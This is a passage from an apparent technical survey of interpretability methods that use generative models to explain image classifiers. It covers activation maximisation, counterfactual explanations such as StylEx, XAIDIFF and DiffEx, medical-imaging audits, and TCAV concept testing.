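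The main weakness was lack of variety. Repeated searches for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, kept producing close-ups of one plant on a green background, much like the photographs that activated the output most. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* addressed this by also learning which codes are likely. It used a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise that someone has added to its input. If $d(x)$ is the cleaned version of $x$ and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise used in training, then

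$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{d(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser's correction points towards more likely inputs, which is what the general rule needs for $u$. This approach worked badly when applied directly to pixels, because the denoiser was a poor model of images and the search moved slowly. A version that cleaned a code by turning it into an image and back gave better and more varied pictures. However, a learned prior makes it hard to separate what comes from the network under study from what comes from the generator, which is why Fel and colleagues avoided one.

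### Searching without gradients

The evolutionary search of Barbalau and colleagues replaces the gradient with trial and error. The user specifies the desired output $y$, such as 100% for one class and 0% for the rest, and the program looks for a code $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(C(G(z))_i - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $C$ is the model under study, $G$ is the generator and $n$ is the number of classes. It starts with 50 random codes and keeps the ten whose outputs are closest to $y$. It makes two copies of each, changes them at random, and keeps the best ten of the resulting 30. This continues until even the worst of the ten is close enough.

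Barbalau and colleagues added momentum, so each random change to a code also includes 30% of the change that produced its parent. A code is kept only if its last change left it among the best, so continuing in that direction is likely to help. With momentum, the search converged 19% faster. They also report that this search found equally good examples in less time than one that followed the gradient.

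One experiment used a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. Gradient methods can't explain such a model directly, because its output changes in jumps. The generator learned from records that the random forest had not seen, so the method still needs data similar to the model's training data.

The search is efficient for long codes. Estimating a gradient by testing each number in the code separately takes one call to the model per number. Barbalau and colleagues say their whole search takes fewer calls than that, on average, to reach 95% confidence. This can't be true of the census experiment, where a code has only four numbers and the first generation alone takes 50 calls.

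### Steering a diffusion model

The generators described so far were trained on fairly narrow collections of images. Text-to-image diffusion models can draw a far wider range of things, but a written prompt doesn't help when the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask for. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) instead guides Stable Diffusion with the gradient of the network under study, adjusting only the diffusion model's inputs and leaving its weights unchanged.

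Stable Diffusion starts with a grid of random numbers $z_T$ and removes noise from it in $T$ steps. In each step, a denoising network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current grid $z_t$, and the program computes

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon .$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ set how much noise remains at each stage. The fraction is an estimate of the finished, noise-free grid, and the last term adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. A decoder $D$ turns the finished grid $z_0$ into pixels.

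At each step, the denoising network predicts the noise twice, once with the encoded prompt $C$ and once with an encoded empty prompt $\varnothing$. The program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Unlike many diffusion procedures, this one adds no new random noise along the way, so the same $z_T$, $C$ and $\varnothing$ always give the same picture, and the program can compute how a small change in any of them would alter it.

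DiG-IN adjusts all three, with separate copies of $C$ and $\varnothing$ for every step:

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \; -L\Bigl(D\bigl(z_0(z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t))\bigr)\Bigr).$$

$L$ is whatever the researcher wants to minimise, such as the negative of a neuron's activation. Its gradient passes back from the network under study to the picture, then through the decoder and every denoising step to the starting noise. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program uses gradient checkpointing, which saves some of them and recalculates the rest as needed.

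In the experiments that compare classifiers, each picture takes 25 denoising steps and the program adjusts the inputs 15 times. That requires 750 runs of the denoising network, not counting the recalculation. The adjustment steps are a hundred times larger for the encoded prompts than for the starting noise, so most of the visible change presumably comes from the prompts.

Even a diffusion model doesn't completely rule out adversarial noise. Augustin and colleagues found it helpful to give the classifier 16 random cut-outs of each picture, with a little added noise, and average the results. DeepDream used the same kind of protection.

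### Where two classifiers disagree

Augustin and colleagues compared two classifiers by synthesising images that maximised the difference between the probabilities the classifiers assigned to the same class. The search started from the prompt "a photograph of" the class. They first compared a vision transformer trained to resist adversarial examples with an ordinary one. The resulting koalas and cabbages kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The resistant network still recognised them, while the ordinary one gave the correct class almost no probability. This supports earlier findings that resistant networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

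The most useful comparison was between a classifier trained on ImageNet and one based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP classifier was not trained on the ImageNet classes and chose the class name that best matched the image. The search found that it labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a metal spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", it accepted an image of those words in front of a starry sky. The classifier apparently responded to parts of the class names. The same errors appeared when a different classifier replaced the ImageNet one.

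Augustin and colleagues then searched a large web collection for real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. The search for "space bar" returned few pictures that fitted the pattern, but the bridge error was common. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Someone could have found that error by examining the existing photographs, although the synthetic images showed where to look.

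For two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the differences were subtler. One called an empty wine glass a "goblet" and the other called it "red wine". One recognised colourful shower curtains but not grey ones, and the other did the reverse. With two published images per class, we can't tell how often such disagreements occur.

### Neurons for different kinds of water

Augustin and colleagues also used DiG-IN to maximise the activation of single neurons in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier. To find a starting prompt, they searched the training set for the five photographs that activated the neuron most and had another model list the objects in them. They then generated pictures of each object, chose the object whose pictures gave the highest activation, and optimised from there.

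The improvement was large for some neurons. Four of them seemed to detect water, but the optimised images showed a different type of water for each. Each neuron's own images activated it at 12.7 or more on average, while those made for the other three gave at most 2.7. Neither photographs nor words would easily have separated these neurons. One of the four had activations of 8.0 and 7.2 on the two training photographs that Augustin and colleagues show, 0.02 and 2.1 on pictures from the prompt "water", and 17.6 and 16.4 on the optimised pictures. Other groups of neurons distinguished yellow leaves on the ground from withered leaves and green bushes.

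The method shows only one of the things that excite a neuron. It also inherits Stable Diffusion's faults, such as badly drawn hands and feet, and may miss a feature that Stable Diffusion can't draw. The same framework can edit a real photograph until the classifier's decision changes.

### Successors to DiG-IN

DiG-IN's adjusted prompts are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (2025) instead searches for a written prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce images that activate the chosen neurons. This gives the user a description as well as an image, but a written prompt can only express features that language can describe.

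Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider this a serious restriction for features inside a network. They demonstrated the risk of involving text by keeping one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while making the pictures match a fixed text more and more closely. The pictures changed drastically, so the text had largely determined what they showed, but this could not be detected from the activation.

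Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no text. It also stops looking for the single best image. The best image under a probability distribution can be quite unlike a typical one, especially when images consist of many numbers. If every pixel value followed an independent bell curve around mid-grey, for example, the most probable image would be uniformly grey, yet practically every image drawn from that distribution would be noise. EnergyDPS therefore draws samples from the distribution

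$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. The logarithm of the right-hand side is $\log p(x) + \beta a(x)$, the familiar sum of a prior and an activation. With $\beta = 1$, an image whose activation is higher by 2 becomes about seven times as likely, relative to its natural probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images.

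EnergyDPS draws a sample by steering the diffusion process as it runs. At each step, it estimates the finished image, computes the activation for that estimate and moves the current noisy image slightly in the direction that would raise the activation. It makes a picture in one run, whereas DiG-IN has to rerun the whole process after every adjustment.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, an image model, and adjusted the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people, who did not know which method had made which images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which also uses a diffusion model and steers it through the prompt. Two AI models gave similar ratings. The study was a small pilot and did not include DiG-IN. EnergyDPS is also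 slower than MACO-style optimisation and needs more memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that its preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies activation maximisation to a diffusion model's own features, so the generator is the network under study. The search adjusts an image's compressed code at one chosen denoising step. It starts from a picture that the model generated while the researchers artificially strengthened the feature. Before each measurement of the feature's activation, the program adds the usual amount of noise for that step, because the model normally receives only noisy codes. The search still needs several penalties adapted to these codes.

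## How can a new sample explain a single decision?

Activation maximisation shows what a class or neuron responds to in general. A person whose loan application a computer has rejected has a narrower question, which is what would have had to be different for the computer to approve it. A counterfactual explanation describes an altered version of the same case that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. They proposed these explanations during a debate over whether EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that counterfactuals can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company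 having to disclose how its model works.

### The nearest input with a different result

Let $x$ be the original input, $f(x)$ the model's score for it and $y'$ the desired score. Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and look for the new input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises distance from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$.

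Suppose a bank's model approves an application if $2x_1 + x_2$ is at least 3, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in convenient units. An applicant at $(0.5, 1)$ scores only 2. The shortest straight line to the boundary runs in the direction $(2, 1)$, and moving $t$ times that far gives a score of

$$2(0.5 + 2t) + (1 + t) = 2 + 5t.$$

The score reaches 3 when $t = 0.2$, so the nearest point on the boundary is $(0.9, 1.2)$. If the applicant's savings can't change, only income can, and the counterfactual is $(1, 1)$. With the squared straight-line distance as $d$ and a desired score of 3, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives a score of 2.83, and setting it to 10 gives 2.98. Both are still rejections, so $\lambda$ has to grow to bring the score closer to 3.

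The choice of distance can change the explanation. If $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes, $(0.9, 1.2)$ costs $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, but $(1, 1)$ costs only 0.5. The best counterfactual then leaves savings alone even though they are free to change. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance of this type because people find it easier to understand an explanation that changes few things. They also divide each change by a measure of how much that variable usually differs between people:

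$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of variable $k$ from its own median.

They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, admission test score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each student, they looked for changes to these inputs that would give an average prediction. With the plain squared distance, some counterfactuals had a race of 0.3 or −1.0. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although the five students in the example had averages between 2.4 and 3.7. The recommended distance left the grade averages unchanged and changed the test scores by plausible amounts.

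For both black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

### Why the nearest image is no explanation

Applying the same objective to the pixels of a photograph usually produces an adversarial example. As in activation maximisation, a speckle too faint to see can affect the score more than everything visible in the photograph, so the nearest image with a different classification is probably the same photograph with such a speckle added. Wachter and colleagues recognised that, with the right distance measure, finding a counterfactual is the same problem as finding an adversarial example. They concluded that a counterfactual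 must both be close to the original and come from a "possible world", and that images would need further research.

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, make this requirement precise. For an original image $x$, a target class $y'$ and two thresholds $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, a counterfactual $x'$ must satisfy

$$d(x', x) \le \delta,$$

$$p_{\mathrm{cl}}(y' \mid x') > p_{\mathrm{cl}}(y \mid x') \ \text{ for every other class } y,$$

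$$p_{\mathrm{data}}(x') \ge \epsilon.$$

They call these conditions closeness, validity and fidelity. Fidelity here means that the image is realistic, not that the explanation is faithful to the network. An adversarial example is also close and valid, and by definition differs from a counterfactual only in its low fidelity.

Nobody can calculate $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, the true probability of a photograph, so Vaeth and colleagues replace it with the distribution a generator has learned and search only among images the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce the speckle, the search has to cross the boundary with something the generator can produce, such as a pair of glasses. Searching a generator's codes in activation maximisation is the same remedy, but here the result must also stay close to a particular image.

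Even a realistic image can be a poor explanation if it differs too much from the original. An arbitrary photograph of a dog differs from a photograph of a cat in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter to the classifier. A useful counterfactual would change one recognisable thing at a time.

### StylEx: changing one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx for this purpose. StylEx is based on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a long list of "style" numbers controls the picture. A single number often controls a single visible attribute, such as how wide an animal's mouth is open. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so it may omit details the classifier relies on.

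StylEx brings the classifier into the generator's training. An encoder $E$ first turns a photograph $x$ into a code. The program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code and converts both into style numbers, from which the generator makes a reconstruction, $x'$. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce the sum

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + L_{\mathrm{reg}} + L_{\mathrm{rec}} + L_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

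The term $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the usual GAN penalty for unrealistic images, and $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 term that regulates how the picture responds to changes in the code. $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ measures how much the reconstruction differs from the photograph. The new term is

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\bigr],$$

which is zero only if the classifier gives the reconstruction and the photograph the same probabilities. If the reconstruction of a diseased retina loses the signs of disease that the classifier uses, this term becomes large, and training pushes the generator to draw them.

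A procedure called AttFind then searches for the style numbers that affect the classifier's decision. To explain the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier assigns to another class, raises and lowers each style number in each image, and records how the dog score changes. The style number with the largest average effect becomes the first attribute. AttFind sets aside the images on which that attribute had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, so it can find attributes that matter only for some images. It discards any style number that increases the dog score on average both when raised and when lowered.

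To explain the classification of one photograph, StylEx tests the attributes on that photograph and shows the most influential ones as separate edits. If no single edit flips the classification, StylEx can add edits one after another until it flips, which took three edits for one leaf.

The researchers tested how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classification, using 1,000 random images for each classifier. They compared StylEx with a version that used AttFind but left the classifier out of the generator's training:

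| Classifier | Classifier left out of training | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age of faces | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender of faces | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or diseased retinas | 0.0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier made almost no difference for faces, presumably because any good face generator produces glasses and beards. It was essential for retinas, because the generator otherwise produced only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so no edit could show what disease looks like. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision, and it took 40 to flip it for 94% of the images. A high flip rate alone doesn't make a good explanation, because a person would struggle to use one with 40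 parts.

People could recognise most of the attributes. In one test, they watched short animations of two attributes changing and had to match them to earlier examples. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for attributes that an earlier method had picked from an ordinary StyleGAN2. Another group described each change in one to four words, and everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the perceived-age classifier.

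### Building a counterfactual from noise

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. A diffusion model can instead learn from a collection of images once, and a classifier can steer it afterwards. Vaeth and colleagues built such a method, XAIDIFF, around their three conditions. It starts with pure noise and, like EnergyDPS, steers each denoising step using an estimate of the finished image. If $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $\hat{x}_0$ the estimate, the direction of the shift is

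$$\nabla_{x_t}\Bigl[\lambda \log p_{\mathrm{cl}}(y' \mid \hat{x}_0) - \lVert \hat{x}_0 - x \rVert_1\Bigr].$$

The first term moves the image towards the target class. The second term, the sum of absolute pixel differences, moves it towards the original photograph. Denoising keeps the image realistic. Earlier diffusion methods started halfway through the process, from a partly noisy copy of the original. Starting from pure noise allows more varied counterfactuals.

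One experiment used small photographs of celebrities without glasses and a classifier that detects glasses. XAIDIFF added visible glasses to the faces, and the classifier's average confidence in "glasses" was 99.5%. Changing the pixels directly also flipped the classifications, with 86.5% confidence, but the change was invisible. Each term in the formula was necessary. Without the distance term, the average distance from the original rose from 0.6 to 4.7, and the faces no longer resembled the people in the photographs. Without the classifier term, the classifier often did not detect glasses.

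The evidence on fidelity is weaker. Vaeth and colleagues measured it as the number of extra bits per pixel value that the diffusion model would need to encode the new image, compared with the original. On the faces, the counterfactuals clearly did better, scoring −0.4 against +1.1 for the adversarial examples. On a set of artificial pictures of sports balls, the scores were +0.3 and +0.4, a difference well within the variation between images. Yet a person could easily tell the two apart, because the football had disappeared from the counterfactuals. The measure is also biased towards the counterfactuals, because it is calculated with the diffusion model that generated them.

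Vaeth and colleagues also introduce "affirmative" examples, which change a counterfactual back to the original class. If the counterfactual adds glasses to a face, its affirmative removes them. On average, the affirmatives were three times closer to the counterfactuals than to the original photographs. Someone who compares an affirmative with its counterfactual therefore sees fewer incidental differences, because the same model generated both. The three conditions don't measure whether this helps people understand the classifier.

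### DiffEx: starting from a list of names

With StylEx, a person has to look at each edit and work out what it shows. DiffEx, introduced in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025), instead starts with named attributes and tests which ones affect the classifier. It uses a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, to generate a hierarchical list of attributes from a few images. For birds, one branch leads from "beak" to "beak shape" and then to options such as "hooked" or "curved".

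An existing editing tool based on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL then applies an attribute $s$ to each of $N$ images. The attribute's influence on class $y$ is

$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s), y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i, y)\right|,$$

where $g(x_i, s)$ is the edited version of image $x_i$ and $C$ gives the classifier's score. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs any training.

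Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, since a list of 100 attributes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. DiffEx therefore uses beam search. It scores the broad groups at the top of the hierarchy, keeps the few with the most influence, and adds more specific attributes from the next level. It keeps an addition only if it increases the influence, and stops when no addition does. The search can miss a pair of attributes that have little influence separately, but it did find some combinations. For example, changing lip colour or eye make-up alone hardly affected a perceived-age classifier, but changing both made it classify the face as much younger.

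The hierarchy also gives more detail than a single label. A "Balbo" beard, which has a separate moustache, raised the perceived age more than a full beard did. Adding a collar made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to output "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. DiffEx also works on whole scenes, which are difficult for a GAN trained on one type of object. Adding a tractor or a dirt road made a classifier more likely to label a place as rural.

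Kazimi and colleagues asked people to identify eight bird attributes from different explanations. Participants chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's low score is unsurprising because its attribution maps can highlight the head but can't show whether the head's colour or crest matters. The test shows that people recognise what DiffEx changes, which is necessary for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that DiffEx found the attributes the classifier uses most.

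DiffEx also listed more attributes than StylEx in every domain the researchers compared. This is weak evidence that it gives a fuller explanation, because the StylEx lists seem to come from the original StylEx paper, which studied different classifiers, and DiffEx's list can be long simply because a language model wrote it. DiffEx's main limitation is that, unlike StylEx, it can't find an attribute missing from that list, however much the classifier relies on it.

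### Known signs and eyeliner in medical images

Medical images are useful for checking these methods because doctors know many signs of disease and can see whether the counterfactuals show them. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks. Three used photographs of the outside of the eye to predict cataract, low haemoglobin and poor blood sugar control. Doctors can see a cataract in such a photograph but are not trained to judge blood sugar from one. Three other tasks used photographs of the retina to predict high blood pressure, smoking and sex, and two used chest X-rays to predict abnormality and race.

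The researchers first checked that each classifier performed well, since there would be little to explain in a poor one. They then trained a StylEx generator on the same images and selected the attributes that most often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel that included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist examined examples with each attribute increased and decreased. The specialist was an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a cardiothoracic radiologist for the X-rays. The specialist suggested what had changed in the image, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might use it.

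| Prediction | Change in the image | Effect on the prediction | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | More likely | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | More likely | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | More likely | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Less prominent vessels on the eye's surface | More likely | Known association |
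| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | More likely | Probably a confounder |
| Poor blood sugar control | Paler edge of the eyelid | More likely | Possible new sign |

Recovering the known signs is good evidence that StylEx can find attributes that matter medically, because nobody had labelled wider veins or narrower arteries for the classifiers or the generator. But the paper presents a selection of the attributes, and the panel couldn't make sense of some others. Each medical interpretation also depended largely on one specialist.

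Adding eyeliner to a photograph makes the classifier predict low haemoglobin. This counterfactual shows that the classifier responds to eyeliner, or to something that the generator changes along with it, but it does not show that eyeliner affects the blood. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the same edit also raised the predicted probability that the person was female, so the classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a clue to sex and age.

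The same reasoning applies when an attribute looks medical. Lang and colleagues suggest that the paler eyelid may reflect disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. The counterfactual shows only that the paler eyelid moves the classifier. Finding out whether diabetes causes it would require studying patients. Lang and colleagues state that they did not design their method to assess causality. *Explaining in Style* similarly warns that an edit changes the classifier's output and not necessarily the true label.

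This limit matters most when someone wants to act on a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues also tested their method on a model of diabetes risk, and one counterfactual gave the insulin level at which a patient's risk score would have been 0.51. Their method treats the variables as independent, so this result doesn't mean that changing the patient's insulin would change the risk of diabetes. They acknowledge that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

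Sometimes the attribute reflected how a hospital had collected its data. Corneal arcus is a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring made the classifier less likely to predict poor blood sugar control, which surprised the panel because blood sugar tends to rise with age. But the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than usual.

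On chest X-rays, exposure affected the classifier's prediction of abnormality. The panel thought this might be because hospitals often use portable machines for their sickest patients, and the quality of those images varies more. The paper describes the images that looked more abnormal as underexposed in one place and overexposed in another. The mechanism is uncertain, but a hospital with different equipment would have reason to test such a classifier before relying on it.

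The panel was especially careful about race. More visible bones on an X-ray made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. This could reflect bone density, but density may depend on environment and living conditions that the data didn't record, so the panel declined to treat the difference as biological. The panel included social scientists partly because a medical specialist working alone might have accepted the biological explanation.

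### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Lang and colleagues expected their method to struggle with skin photographs, which vary in background, lighting and camera angle. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied such images with another GAN-based method in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes an audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. The five were two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; two academic classifiers, DeepDerm and ModelDerm; and SIIM-ISIC, a close copy of the winner of a 2020 competition.

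The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two collections. One collection had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and the other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking artefacts of the generator for features that influence the classifier. The researchers also changed the training method to discourage edits that don't affect the classifier's output.

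Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had labelled malignant. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words. The researchers had removed pairs with visible flaws and pairs that didn't produce the intended classifications, so the results cover only cases where the generators worked.

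For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigmentation, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker lesions were usually rated as more malignant by the classifier, as they would be by a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on the dermatoscope images, a type that was not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to other signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular pigment networks and a larger number of colours.

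The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. They usually rated dermatoscope images as more benign when hair was present. Skin grooves had the same effect on Scanoma and ModelDerm but rarely appeared in the counterfactuals for the others. Some classifiers rated pinker images as more benign, while others rated them as more malignant. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that recommends using these background features, though hair and grooves may give indirect clues about a person's age or the lesion's location.

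Pinkness was also the one attribute the researchers could test without a generator, because a simple program can shift an image's colour without changing anything else. They did this to all 20,260 dermatoscope images. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence that the method had identified a real influence on the classifiers, at least for colour. The researchers had no equally reliable way to add or remove a pigment network.

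Darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs, and it consistently made the lesion look more malignant. This difference appeared most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators couldn't separate skin tone from lighting, so it isn't clear which one the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues consider both worrying. Cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin, so even a dependence on lighting could disadvantage people with darker skin.

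The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which image in a pair looked malignant, but some other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five did well on a third collection of images, which they had not been trained on. Counterfactuals can help developers find out why a classifier fails, but developers still need to measure how often it fails.

### Retinas and tissue slides since 2025

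Newer medical studies use diffusion models instead of GANs. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes a diffusion model for two common types of retinal image, photographs of the back of the eye and optical coherence tomography scans. Besides explaining classifiers, it proposes using counterfactuals to train medical staff and to show patients the possible consequences of their actions. These additional uses require medically accurate images. A picture of how a healthy eye might look with disease misleads a patient if it shows only what the classifier has learned to associate with disease.

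Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, studied microscope slides of tumours. One of their classifiers predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers, from slides of 582 patients. Their method, MoPaDi, uses an encoder to summarise a small square of a slide as 512 numbers, $z$. A diffusion model can then rebuild the square from $z$ and a noise pattern, $x_T$, derived from the original square. Keeping the same $x_T$ when editing the square helps preserve unrelated details.

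The classifier works on the 512 numbers, which makes the edit much like the loan example. There, the shortest path to approval followed the model's weights, $(2, 1)$. For its simplest classifiers, MoPaDi also moves along the weights, which form a direction $d$ in the space of 512 numbers, and then draws the result:

$$\hat{z} = z + 512\,\alpha\,d, \qquad \hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z}).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $D$ is the diffusion model. Predicting microsatellite instability is harder because each patient has one label but many squares of tissue. For this task, the classifier combines all the squares, using a learned attention weight for each. MoPaDi edits the squares that contribute most to the prediction, changing them in the direction of the gradient.

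Laboratories dye tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the colours vary between laboratories. A classifier might therefore rely on the dye instead of the tissue. Žigutytė and colleagues separated changes in colour from changes in tissue structure in their counterfactuals, and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in predicted microsatellite instability. They also had pathologists describe what appeared or disappeared in the images, and separately tested whether experts could tell synthetic image tiles from real ones.

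Like the earlier medical studies, the MoPaDi study presents the edits as explanations of the classifier and does not claim that they show biological causes. The researchers also compared the trends with those from independent classifiers, a valuable check because the classifiers that guide the edits depend on MoPaDi's own encoder. A hospital with a different classifier couldn't use the method on it directly. It would first need a way to translate that classifier's outputs into changes to MoPaDi's 512 numbers.

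## Can a generator find concepts that nobody thought to test?

DiffEx can test only the attributes on its list. Tests of whole concepts are similarly limited when a person has to think of each concept and collect pictures of it. Several newer methods use a generator for this work. Some adjust the generator or its prompts until its pictures have the desired effect on the network, and others use an AI agent to choose what to draw next.

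### Testing a concept that someone has chosen

The best-known test of a chosen concept is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues used to get their striped-zebra result. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. A program records the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

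The program then takes a zebra photograph $x$ and computes

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer and $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. $S(x)$ is a directional derivative. It is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. With only two activations, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ would give $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so stripes would count in favour of "zebra" for that photograph.

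The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}.$$

If the derivative is positive for 83 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.83. The size of the derivative doesn't affect the score, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score in all 100 photographs gets 1.0, which is higher than the score for a concept that raises it strongly in 83.

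Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, and Kim and colleagues warn that such a direction is meaningless. To guard against this, they repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. As another check, they used activation maximisation to synthesise patterns that matched the directions for "knitted texture" and "corgi", and the patterns resembled knitting and corgis. On a dataset where they knew roughly how much a concept mattered, the scores closely followed its known importance.

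These checks help to establish that a concept on the user's list matters. They can't add a concept to the list.

### Why cutting up photographs gives patches of zebra

The first attempts to automate the list of concepts took them from photographs of the class itself. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) calls these retrieval methods and describes four. ACE cuts the photographs into segments at several scales, groups similar segments and computes a TCAV score for each group. EAC uses a more precise segmentation model. CRAFT breaks concepts down repeatedly across the network's layers, and Lens treats finding concepts and measuring their importance as one mathematical problem.

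The stripes in a segment of a zebra photograph are always zebra stripes, and they appear with short fur and the curve of a flank. If a group of such segments scores highly, the network may be responding to the stripes or to anything else the segments share. Pictures of striped shirts, barcodes and zebra crossings would isolate the stripes much better, but they can't be cut from photographs of zebras. The advantage of retrieval is that every segment comes from an image of the kind the network has to classify.

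### Training a generator to raise the score

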